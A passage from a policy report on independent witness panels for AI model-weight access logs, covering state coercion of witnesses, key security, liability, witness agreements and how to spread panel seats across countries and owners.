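A state could try the same approach to forge a witness's cosignatures. Levison was able to obey because he could copy the keys. His customers learned that something was wrong only because he shut the company down, and few witnesses would shut down over one developer's log.

Britain's notice to Apple shows that one country's secret order can cover users in other countries. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly told Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers later that month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep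 even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice limited to British users.

Apple could afford a legal fight and could withdraw a product from one country. A witness with staff in several countries is in a weaker position, because any of those governments can pressure the people who control its key. Overseers should therefore count a witness under every country where someone can use or reset that key, not only the country where it is registered. This matters most for the large accounting firms, which have offices almost everywhere.

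Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned it, and they had the machines designed so that the two agencies could read the messages. The owners hid behind a law firm in Liechtenstein and shares that carried no names. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Reporters in three countries revealed the arrangement in February 2020. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary committee concluded that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company.

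Customers thought neutrality was part of what they were buying. For a witness panel, a rigged supplier is the more worrying possibility. Suppose three of five witnesses buy the same signing device, which the manufacturer has designed to generate keys that the manufacturer can guess. The manufacturer's hidden owner can then sign for all three without sending anyone an order, and the witnesses, though honest, would notice nothing.

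Overseers can ask each witness and device maker to name its ultimate owners, but asking might not have exposed the hidden owners of Crypto AG. A more effective safeguard is to let no more than one witness on a 4-of-5 panel use devices from the same maker, the same limit that applies to other forms of common control. Each witness can also add its own random numbers, from dice if necessary, when it generates its key.

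### Pressure on the developer

A state can also pressure the developer instead of the witnesses. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon had used a version of Anthropic's Claude models since 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets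 the government direct private industry.

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Anthropic about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

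On August 27 the California court, the first to rule on the merits, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic went beyond the law he relied on. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models during a war, but the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

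The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, whereas the law in the California case uses the word "adversary". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish speech. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

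On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

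Whoever wins, Hegseth's announcement shows how a government could drive witnesses off a panel without sending them any orders. Taken literally, it would have forced out an accounting firm or security company with a Pentagon contract, and perhaps a university with military research grants. Two departures would have stopped a fail-closed 4-of-5 log. The court set the ban aside six months later, but a cautious witness would have left in the first week. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower, covering only the use of Anthropic's products in federal contracts. Cosigning does not require using those products, though some contractors may drop the company altogether to be safe.

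Overseers should ask how much of a witness's income comes from the developer's home government. A firm that would lose a large share of its revenue by staying on as a witness has the same reason to give in to pressure as an auditor with one dominant client.

The Defense Production Act was never tested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* on Lawfare, argued that the Act's reach would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. He noted that the Biden administration had used the Act only to collect information from AI companies, and that Hegseth was probably threatening its much stronger powers of compulsion. Hegseth wanted the service without restrictions, so a demand for the weights themselves would raise the question again on different facts.

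### If a state takes the weights by order

If a government orders a developer to hand over a copy of its weights and keep quiet about it, how much witnesses could help a later inquiry depends on how the state and the developer carry out the transfer.

| What happens | What the witnesses' records could later help to prove |
|---|---|
| The developer logs the export truthfully | The entry dates from that day and nobody has changed it |
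| The developer logs the export as a routine backup | The date and wording of the entry, but not that it is false |
| The developer copies the weights by a route that bypasses the log | Nothing |
| The developer logs the export and later removes the entry | The log has been rewritten, unless enough witnesses obeyed the state too |
| Officials seize the machines | The checkpoints stopped at a particular time |

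A witness would not know at the time, in any of these cases, that the state had taken the weights. It would see a new root hash on a padded log, as it does every ten seconds. A false description is the easiest method for the state, because no witness has to cooperate.

Bypassing the log is harder if the key-release machine requires a cosigned entry, because someone then has to change the machine's software or copy the weights from a server that has already decrypted them. Officials sometimes avoid a record in much simpler ways. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that the court that supervises section 702 criticised American agencies this year for searching Americans' messages with filtering tools and not logging the searches. The ruling is still secret and the article is a critic's account based on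 press reports, but it describes a log that failed because its users decided that some searches did not count as entries. An access log needs a definition of "access" that does not let its users decide what counts.

A government may not need an order to copy a model's weights if the model is already on its systems. According to the California court, Anthropic's part in putting Claude on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or a contractor. The company cannot see the prompts or shut the model down. Its log could record the delivery, but it would not show an administrator of those systems copying the weights a month later. The overseers could require recipients to keep their own cosigned logs as a condition of delivery, though a defence ministry would probably refuse.

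When the developer logs a secret order, it can include a hash of the order in the entry. The witnesses learn nothing from this, because the entry is salted. If the gag order later expires, the developer can publish the order, the entry and the salt, and anyone can check that they match and when the developer logged the entry. The developer's lawyers would need to confirm beforehand that writing this into a sealed log does not count as disclosure. Without such an entry, a company that had obeyed a secret order might find it hard to prove that it had not sold the weights.

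If the state orders the developer to delete the salt afterwards, the overseers should treat it like any other lost salt.

### Spreading the witnesses across countries

On a 4-of-5 panel, no state should have power over more than one witness, because two can block the log. On a 5-of-7 panel the limit is two, because it takes three witnesses to block the log or create a split view.

Allied governments may act together, which makes it misleading to count witnesses country by country. A 5-of-7 panel might have two American witnesses, two British ones, and one each in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil. Neither Washington nor London can do much alone, but together they have power over four witnesses, enough to create a split view or block the log, though not to erase an entry that all seven have cosigned. If the developer's overseers think the two governments might act together, they should choose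 only two witnesses from the two countries combined. The other five must then come from countries that rarely cooperate with either, where it may be hard to find competent witnesses whose own governments are less of a worry.

### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

If Levison had kept his keys in a device that never exports them, he could not have printed them out. But officials could still have seized the device, connected it to their own computer and had it sign whatever they liked.

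If the witnesses' signing devices refused to sign contradictory checkpoints, a state that seized all five still could not create a split view. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a split view needs eight signatures, four for each version of the log, and the devices could supply only five.

The state would then have to replace the devices' software or use any procedure the maker provides for resetting a stored checkpoint. A reset should therefore erase the old key, so that the overseers have to approve a new one.

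### Software that others can rebuild

A state can order the software's supplier to send one witness a doctored update. If the software is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source code and get a file that matches the supplier's byte for byte, so an update altered for one witness would not match the compiled version.

The ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device for running witnesses, also has a public log of its software releases. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians hold 15 of the devices, partly to reduce the risk that someone coerces the team behind them. The same post treats all 15 as a single "reputational unit" because one team, TrustFabric, operates the network. The devices therefore protect well against a police raid on one custodian, but much less against an order to TrustFabric.

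Reproducible software helps only if somebody rebuilds it. The overseers could pay a university to do so for every release and publish the result before any witness installs the update. This would catch a secret change to the distributed file, but not a flaw hidden in the published source.

### Published cosignatures

If every witness publishes each cosignature it makes, a state that wants a false checkpoint cosigned must either keep the cosignature off the witness's public list or let it appear there, which is the choice that Syta and colleagues described. The key-release machine can keep the cosignatures it has accepted, and the overseers can look each of them up in the lists. A missing cosignature shows that someone has used the witness's key in secret, while a listed one makes the false checkpoint public, so anyone can compare it with the others.

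The state could have the witness show overseers one list and everyone else another. Overseers can make this difficult by fetching the lists from several networks without identifying themselves, or by asking the other witnesses to keep copies.

### Why warrant canaries are weak

A warrant canary is a regular statement that an organisation has received no secret orders. If an order arrives, the organisation stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. The idea depends on the law treating silence differently from speech. No American court is known to have ruled on whether a judge can order someone to keep publishing a canary that has become false. In 2015, Australia closed the loophole for one kind of warrant by making it a crime to disclose whether or not a warrant for a journalist's data exists.

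Missing canaries are also usually false alarms. If each of five witnesses forgets its monthly statement once every three years, they would produce about 1.7 false alarms a year. If a secret order reaches one of the five once every ten years, secret orders would cause about 6% of missing canaries. The overseers would soon learn to wait for next month's statement before acting.

A more useful provision in a witness's agreement is a right to resign. The agreement should let the witness leave at once, without giving a reason, and commit it to leaving before it signs anything false. Resignations would be much rarer than forgotten statements, so the overseers could investigate each one. They could compare every other witness's checkpoints that day and remove the departing witness's key from the accepted list. A court could order a witness to stay, but it would then have to compel the witness to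 act, not just to keep quiet.

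## Who is liable when a witness fails

Whether a witness has to pay for losses caused by its mistake depends mostly on what it promised and to whom. California enacted two laws on auditing AI in September 2026, but neither mentions witnesses or cosignatures. For now, the witness and the developer have to settle most questions of liability in their agreement.

### What a witness states by cosigning

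A cosignature covers only what the witness itself has seen of the log. Möller, in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, pointed out how little this tells someone who has none of the witness's earlier cosignatures. He concluded that a single cosignature describes the state of the witness, which now has the information to detect a later rewrite, and makes no claim about the state of the log. In a later message, Möller divided a cosignature into three statements by the witness:

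1. It has seen the log publish this version.
2. At the stated time, this is the latest version it has seen from that log.
3. This version contains every entry that the witness has ever cosigned for that log.

He thinks it is confusing to add that the log is append-only. The difference could decide a court case. If the developer shows other people a conflicting version that the witness never saw, all three statements remain true.

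None of the three concerns whether anyone authorised an access, so a witness that cosigns a correctly logged theft has stated nothing false.

A developer can also add extra lines to a checkpoint, such as one claiming that management approved every access. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the shorter of the two signature types covers these lines, but the witness vouches for them only if its operator says so. The longer type leaves them out of the signed message. Someone who saw a famous firm's signature beneath such a line could easily think the firm had vouched for it, so the witness agreement should ban extra lines. It should also require a real time on every cosignature, because the longer type lets a witness set the time to zero, in which case it doesn't state whether it has seen a larger version of the log.

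### Signing a false view

Suppose a thief steals the log's signing key, and three witnesses on a 4-of-5 panel sign a version that omits the theft. The developer can sue the three for breaking their agreements. If the developer's own managers made the false version, they would be unlikely to sue the witnesses who helped them. The regulator, insurer and investors who relied on that version therefore need their own right to sue.

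Each of the three witnesses could have prevented the split view by refusing to sign. If a fourth had also signed both versions, each could argue that the fraud would have succeeded without its signature. A single false cosignature would do no damage, because the false version could not reach a quorum. The agreement can avoid these arguments by setting a fixed payment for any false cosignature, whether or not it caused a loss.

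If the thief then used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would probably sue the developer first. AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025) bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but still lets it offer evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault. The law does not mention witnesses, but a developer could try to use that exception to shift blame to a witness the hospital had never heard of.

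### Missing an outage

Suppose the developer's logging system fails at two in the morning, a thief copies the weights at three, and nobody at the witness notices the missing checkpoints until nine. The overseers have lost seven hours, but the witness has signed nothing false, so they have a claim against the witness only if it promised to watch for gaps and report them by a deadline.

The witness's own server can also fail. A 4-of-5 panel tolerates one outage, but two at once block a fail-closed log, and each witness can then blame the other. If 1% of servers restart every hour, as assumed earlier, a day-long block would cost the developer about 2.7 hours of revenue. That is about $150,000 for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and about $6 million for one with $20 billion. A witness that earns $100,000 a year from the developer could not sensibly accept liability for the larger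 loss.

### Keeping quiet about an inconsistency

Suppose a witness refuses a checkpoint that contradicts one it has signed, tells nobody, and goes on cosigning the genuine log. Whether its later cosignatures are false may depend on the signature type. With the shorter type, the witness states only that this is the largest consistent version of the log it has seen, which is true. With the longer type, which the specification recommends for new systems, it states that the version is consistent with all other historical views it has observed, which seems false unless a court decides that a version the witness rejected doesn't count as a view.

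The drafters were probably not thinking about lawsuits, so the overseers should write the witness's duty to report into the agreement and sign it themselves. If only the developer and the witness sign, only the developer can enforce that duty, and a report would be about the developer's own misconduct. Even if the overseers sign, a secret order could override the duty.

### Raising a false alarm

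A false alarm is most likely to come from a witness that accuses the developer without producing two conflicting checkpoints signed by the developer's key. For example, a bug might cause the witness's software to reject a valid proof, and an employee might then tell a journalist that the developer had rewritten its log. If the developer were worth $10 billion and its shares fell by 2%, shareholders would lose $200 million, or 2,000 times the witness's annual fee.

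Brundage and colleagues worry that a company might sue an auditor over honest findings that damaged its products' reputation or its share price. A witness is easier to protect from such a claim because the developer signed both of the checkpoints that the witness reports as conflicting. If they do conflict, the witness should owe nothing, even if the cause was an innocent crash.

An unproven alarm should not stop the key-release machine. If managers shut down their servers because of an accusation alone, the witness can argue that the shutdown was the managers' choice. But if the witness had promised not to accuse anyone without evidence, the developer would still have a strong claim for its other losses.

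### How the answer changes with the type of witness

California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI audits, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person also has to show that the witness owed them a duty. Whether a cosignature creates such a duty could be hard to settle, since anyone can copy it and rely on it years later.

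An accounting firm acting as a witness will want to know how many outside parties could claim to have relied on its signature. The law on this may differ between countries, so the firm's agreement should name the parties entitled to rely on the signature, such as the overseers, the regulator and the insurer. The firm's lawyers would have to check whether that list would bind anyone not on it.

The second California law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before carrying out a "covered AI audit" in the state, which assesses the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm that only checks hashes probably doesn't have to register, but one that advertised its cosignature as proof of legal compliance might. The law also bars registered auditors from evaluating a control that they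 materially operated for the same client, so a firm that witnessed the log might be unable to audit it. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. The law does not protect auditors from private lawsuits.

Before appointing a government institute, the developer should find out whether anyone can sue it, and in which court. If nobody can, the overseers can still publish its failures and remove its key. The institute will not want people to mistake its cosignature for official approval of the developer's security. California's register must carry a prominent statement that listing an auditor is not a state endorsement, and an institute could publish a similar statement beside its key.

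A lawsuit against a small nonprofit might close it without recovering much money. Insurance could help, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. A nonprofit should check that its policy covers cosigning an AI developer's log, because an insurer might treat this as excluded work even though checking hashes involves no AI. If there is a 1% chance of a claim each year, insurance would cost at least $10,000 a year for $1 million of cover, and at least $2 million a year to cover the $200 million fall in share value.

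A rival developer serving as a witness can afford to pay damages but may profit from failing in that role. If it launched a product two days before the developer did, the developer would struggle to prove that the rival had used the log's size to choose the date. The agreement should forbid using the data for anything except cosigning and set a fixed payment for breaches, but padding the log is better protection. An accusation by a rival could also lead to claims under advertising and disparagement laws, which DigiCert's lawyers cited against Sectigo. Two developers that witness each other's logs might agree to waive all such claims, but they should not be able to waive the overseers' claims.

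### How much a witness should stand to lose

Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees. Auditors might then refuse to work on the riskiest systems, where independent checks are most valuable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stresses the opposite danger, that people who cannot be sued have less reason to take care.

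A simple example combines the two concerns. A small witness receives $100,000 a year and spends $60,000 running its server. For another $20,000 it can test its software properly and keep its key safe, which cuts the yearly chance of a harmful failure from 5% to 1%. Let L be the amount it must pay after a failure, and assume that every failure is discovered.

- The extra care pays for itself if 0.04 × L is more than $20,000, so L must be above $500,000.
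- A careful witness breaks even or better if 0.01 × L is at most $20,000, so L must be no higher than $2 million.

If the agreement capped L at $1 million, a careful witness would expect to make $10,000 a year and a careless one to lose $10,000. The real figures will differ, but overseers can ask each candidate for its costs and do the same calculation. The cap should not apply to a witness that knowingly signs a false version.

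This reasoning fails for a nonprofit with only $200,000 in the bank, because it cannot lose more than that. The extra care would save it $8,000 a year on average but cost $20,000. Insurance would make more money available to victims but could further weaken the nonprofit's incentive to take care, unless the insurer required regular tests, such as the monthly altered-proof test, which is cheap. A nonprofit may care more about losing its seat and its reputation than about any payment.

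### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose narrow safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who work in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the auditor or researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers also could not punish them by suspending their accounts, which matters to a witness that also evaluates the developer's models.

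The paper warns against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm. The first version of SB 813, a California bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, shows how this could happen. Private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers and users a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, which employs one of Brundage's co-authors, hoped to become one of these bodies.

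The committee imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, used it anyway and killed a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer, and the certifier would have risked only its official designation. The committee also feared that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The final law weakens the developer's protection further. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

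The bill would have protected the developer, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to protect the auditor. Protecting both could leave a victim with nobody to sue. A safe harbour for witnesses can avoid this by covering only two acts: refusing to sign after a failed proof, and publishing two conflicting checkpoints signed by the developer. The developer would remain liable for its log, and a witness that signed without checking would have no protection. Courts could also apply this rule more easily than one for auditors, because two signatures are easier to verify than an auditor's good faith.

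Developers need not wait for legislation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they make similar promises by contract. But a developer's promise not to sue does not bind its shareholders or customers, so the developer should also agree to cover the witness's legal costs and any damages if someone else sues over an alarm the witness raised in good faith.

### Terms of a witness agreement

| Term | What the agreement should provide |
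|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, the witness and the overseers sign, and each can enforce it |
| Scope | The exact statement that a cosignature makes, who may rely on it, and that it is not an audit |
| Service level | A yearly uptime target, a deadline for reporting missing checkpoints, and replacement instead of damages for ordinary outages |
| Reporting | A named contact outside the developer, a second contact in case the first does nothing, and a deadline in hours |
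| Confidentiality | Secrecy for what the witness learns, except for signed checkpoints and reports of a suspected rewrite |
| Indemnity | The developer pays for lawsuits over honest alarms, and the witness pays up to a cap for careless failures and without limit for deliberate ones |
| Exit | The witness can resign at once, the overseers can remove it, and the developer cannot remove it alone |

The confidentiality clause needs the most care. Technology trade groups want auditors to keep clients' information secret unless the law compels disclosure, according to a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under that rule, a witness that found a rewritten log might have to stay silent, because its duty to report would come from a contract, not a law.

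The same document quotes a proposal from Anthropic that would suit a witness better. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but could generally publish anything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct during a review. A witness has to keep checkpoints to do its job, so the agreement should state that checkpoints are not confidential. The agreement should also protect the witness's staff. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to punish employees who report violations to the Attorney General, and a witness could promise not to punish employees who report violations to the overseers.

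Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* is a useful precedent for exit terms. Companies that apply to run certificate logs for Chrome assert that they are independent of the existing operators, and must tell Google as soon as possible if that changes. Google can remove a log at any time and for any reason. Overseers should have the same power over a witness, but a developer with that power could remove a witness that was about to raise an alarm.

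A witness's duties to report and keep records should continue after it leaves. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents supporting their findings for at least ten years. With one checkpoint of about 200 bytes every ten seconds, ten years of checkpoints would take up only about 6 GB.

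## Putting a panel together and changing it

On the web, browser makers choose the log operators. No one has that role for AI developers, so unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer steps in, a developer will pick its own witnesses, set the quorum and decide when to replace a witness.

### Who controls the list

The key-release machine has a list of witness keys it accepts, and whoever can edit that list chooses the witnesses. A developer could announce seven respected witnesses under a 5-of-7 rule and later secretly put three of its own keys on the list. Two contradictory versions of the log would then each need only two signatures from the announced witnesses, which the developer could get even if those witnesses were honest.

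The machine should refuse any new witness list that the overseers have not signed. The list should also fix the quorum, because lowering it from five to four would cut the number of bad witnesses needed for a split view from three to one. If the developer enters each new list in the access log, the witnesses cosign it with everything else, and nobody can later claim that a different panel was in force.

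The overseers could be several bodies with different weaknesses. A regulator can make the developer accept a panel but may favour institutes from its own country. An insurer that covers theft wants the thief caught, but it has less reason to care about a secret transfer to a government if its policy doesn't cover one. The board knows the company best but answers to its shareholders. If each holds a key and approving a list takes two keys, none of them can pack the panel alone.

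Customers could insist on witnesses too, but it would be wasteful for each to build its own panel. Mozilla avoids similar duplication for web certificate logs by recognising the logs on Chrome's list instead of running its own application process (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). It still requires signatures from at least two different operators and reserves the right to disqualify any log. A bank that buys access to a model could likewise adopt the overseers' list and keep a veto over individual witnesses.

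The developer should have some say before a witness is appointed, since witnesses send replies into the developer's network and learn of its outages. The developer could have two weeks to object to a candidate and give reasons. An objection at that stage does little harm, because the candidate has not yet seen anything the developer might want to hide.

### How working systems choose their members

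Google tests a new certificate log before adding it to Chrome, including whether the log looks the same from every point of view. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. They discuss cases in public, and before removing a log they check what the removal might affect.

Acer's slides name eight log operators. At least four (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google and Let's Encrypt) are American, so a developer that recruited from this pool could easily end up with a panel that one government can direct. Ivezic (2026) notes in *First External Operators Apply to Chrome's Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* that another of the eight, TrustAsia, is in Shanghai and has run Chrome-accepted logs since 2021. Ivezic adds that Chrome will still decide whom its users trust, however many countries take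 part in its new certificate system.

SecurityWeek reports that Google will invite only operators that had a usable log in Chrome before February 1, 2026 to the first public round of that system. This rule selects proven organisations but excludes newcomers for a while. No organisation is publicly known to have witnessed an access log, so overseers cannot ask for that experience, but they can treat a well-run certificate log as good evidence of competence.

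The Witness Network keeps shared lists of logs that want witnesses. These lists help logs find witnesses but do not determine which witnesses a verifier should trust. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that updates its copy of the lists automatically every 15 minutes. If the lists' maintainers deleted a log by mistake, several witnesses might stop signing for it at about the same time. An access log should stay off public lists because an entry would reveal the log's existence. The overseers can instead give each witness the log's public key directly.

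A developer could not yet build a fail-closed panel from the witnesses these operators describe. Geomys describes its witness as a staging instance that uses software keys and is not connected to phone pagers. Google monitors its staging witnesses, but a failure does not page anyone, and its production witness is not finished. Google does invite anyone who needs guaranteed service to get in touch.

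The ArmoredWitness network shows how practical problems can lead to common control. In its predecessor, OmniWitness, participants ran the software themselves, and transparency.dev reports that updating the software and the list of logs was hard. The ArmoredWitness team solved this with identical devices that take their updates from one source, which gave a single team control over all 15. For a weight-access log, it is better to have seven operators who install updates separately, even if some of them are a week late.

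The internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has one key at the top of its chain of signatures. ICANN, which coordinates the system, invites outsiders to take part in the ceremonies that use this key. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, these outsiders are unpaid volunteers who must pass a background check. None may come from ICANN, its affiliate PTI or the company Verisign, which manage the top of the system. The original rules, from ICANN (2010), also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, which now houses the government's AI institute, CAISI. A similar rule for access logs would bar people from the developer and its suppliers, and perhaps from the home government's AI institute too.

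IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current members from 17 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Tanzania. Only three are from the United States. Twelve more people are backups. This suggests that a panel can recruit capable outsiders from well beyond a country's usual allies. But most members attend at most two ceremonies a year, which is much easier than keeping a server running at all hours.

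Tor hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. About ten directory authorities agree on which computers belong to the network. According to the Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations*, the authorities decide together whom to add to their group or remove from it. Only a small minority may work for Tor or sit on its board, and Tor's developers or users can replace authorities that lose their trust.

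Letting the witnesses decide appointments and removals keeps the organisation from packing the group, but it gives the founding members a large influence on who comes later. If four of a log's seven witnesses came from allied countries, they could vote out the others one by one. Witnesses should therefore be able to comment on these decisions but not make them.

### A seven-seat panel

Suppose a developer in California wants a 5-of-7 panel with one organisation of each kind. It appoints four American witnesses (CAISI, a rival developer, an audit firm and a nonprofit) along with the UK's AI Security Institute, a Canadian university and a Swedish server operator. Three bad witnesses can create a split view or block a fail-closed log, so the US government could do either without help from abroad. With a fifth witness, it could erase an entry that all seven had cosigned.

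The table shows two ways to reduce this risk. In one, no state can direct more than two seats. In the other, the United States, Britain and Canada, which share intelligence closely, count as a single bloc with at most two seats. The new members are hypothetical.

| | Original panel | Two seats per state | Two seats per bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | CAISSI | Brazilian internet registry | Brazilian internet registry |
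| Seat 2 | American rival | American rival | American rival |
| Seat 3 | American audit firm | Swiss security firm | Swiss security firm |
| Seat 4 | American nonprofit | American nonprofit | Japanese university |
| Seat 5 | UK institute | UK institute | UK institute |
| Seat 6 | Canadian university | Canadian university | Chilean internet registry |
| Seat 7 | Swedish operator | Swedish operator | Swedish operator |
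| Seats the US can direct | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Seats the US, UK and Canada can direct together | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of a split view if the US tries | 100% | 79% | 12% |

The last row assumes that every American witness obeys its government, that the British and Canadian witnesses each go along half the time, and that each of the others has a 5% chance of being bad. The percentages are illustrative, but the limit per state seems to achieve little when two American allies hold the next seats.

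The organisations that lose their seats can still help. CAISSI can receive checkpoints as an uncounted witness, and the audit firm can audit the log. The nonprofit could keep an encrypted mirror, and the Canadian university could test the witnesses.

Deciding which countries belong to the same bloc is a matter of judgement. Sweden belongs to NATO, and Japan has a security treaty with the United States. If those two governments each complied with a fifth of American requests, the 12% would rise to 27%. Overseers who consider that likely should replace one of the two, though each replacement makes it harder to find operators who are both competent and politically distant from the United States.

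The limit of two also applies to owners, large funders and suppliers. Before each appointment, overseers should ask who owns the witness, who provides more than a tenth of its income, who hosts its server and who made its signing device. With seven seats and at most two per supplier, a panel needs at least four hosting companies, four device makers and four independently written witness programs. Geomys and Google already run different programs, but a panel would need two more.

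The choice of hosting company can undo some of the benefit of spreading witnesses across countries. If the Swedish operator and the Chilean registry both rented servers from an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to switch the servers off, though it could not forge the witnesses' signatures as long as they kept their keys in their own devices. If the rival's witness were missing too, the log would be without three witnesses, enough to block it.

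### Testing the panel

The panel with two seats per bloc has to withstand several kinds of attacker, and a change that helps against one can help another.

A foreign intelligence service that has copied the weights and stolen the log's signing key cannot legally order any of the seven witnesses to cooperate. It has to break into at least three to show the inspectors a version of the log that omits the theft. If each break-in has an independent 5% chance of success, the service has a 0.4% chance of reaching three. But a small registry in Chile may get less help from intelligence agencies than an American or British witness would. If break-ins at the five witnesses outside the bloc were twice as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to 1.6%. Spreading the seats makes an order from Washington much less effective but could make a foreign service about four times as likely to hide a theft.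 The developer can reduce this risk by paying for secure signing devices and for inspections of the smaller witnesses.

The developer's managers could pressure three of the witnesses to help with a cover-up, a flaw that counting countries does not reveal. The Swiss firm depends on the developer for fees, the UK institute for access to models, and the rival for a cosignature on its own log if the two witness each other. If all three signed a false version, the developer would have its split view. Overseers should therefore apply the rule that no party may influence more than two seats to the developer as well. Paying the Swiss firm from a fund that the developer does not control would reduce the developer's influence to two seats, and assigning the rival a different witness would reduce it to one.

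This kind of pressure is more likely to make a witness stay silent than give a false signature, so publishing checkpoints automatically matters as much here as the choice of witnesses.

If American police seized the developer's log server, the checkpoints would stop, but six witnesses abroad would still hold the last one. Officials could not later produce an altered log without contradicting that checkpoint. If the American police also seized the rival's witness server, the other six could keep a working log going. If British police took the UK institute's server as well, the log would need signatures from all five remaining witnesses on every checkpoint and would lack a quorum for about eight hours in the week before spare witnesses took over. Under the original panel, raids on four American offices in one morning would have immediately stopped a fail-closed log.

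Hidden ownership is more dangerous than a raid. If the Swiss firm secretly belonged to an American agency, as Crypto AG once did, the chance of a split view would rise from 12% to 59%, because the agency could already count on two seats. A panel at its limit has no margin for this. Replacing the UK institute with a witness outside the bloc would reduce the original 12% chance to about 3%, but the panel would lose an organisation whose staff the government can vet.

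The rival might refuse to sign. The six remaining witnesses would still form a quorum even if one of them were down for maintenance. If the overseers brought in a spare within a week, the developer could expect to lose about 15 minutes. A refusal on launch day would therefore be annoying but do little harm, unless two other witnesses were also offline.

### Rules for changes

Over ten years, almost every seat on a panel will change hands at least once, so the agreement should specify in advance what happens in each case.

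| Event | Immediate step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may have stolen a witness's key | Overseers remove the key from the list | The witness returns with a new key after an inspection |
| A signing device breaks and its key is lost | The witness reports an outage | Overseers approve a new key |
| An outage lasts more than a day | Overseers alert a spare witness | The spare takes the seat after a week |
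| A merger would break the limit of two | The witness reports the deal when it is signed | The witness gives up its seat before the deal closes |
| A witness reaches the end of its term | Overseers name a successor | They replace one seat at a time |
| Someone accuses a witness of misconduct | The witness keeps its seat for now | Overseers hear both sides and publish a decision |

### Stolen and retired keys

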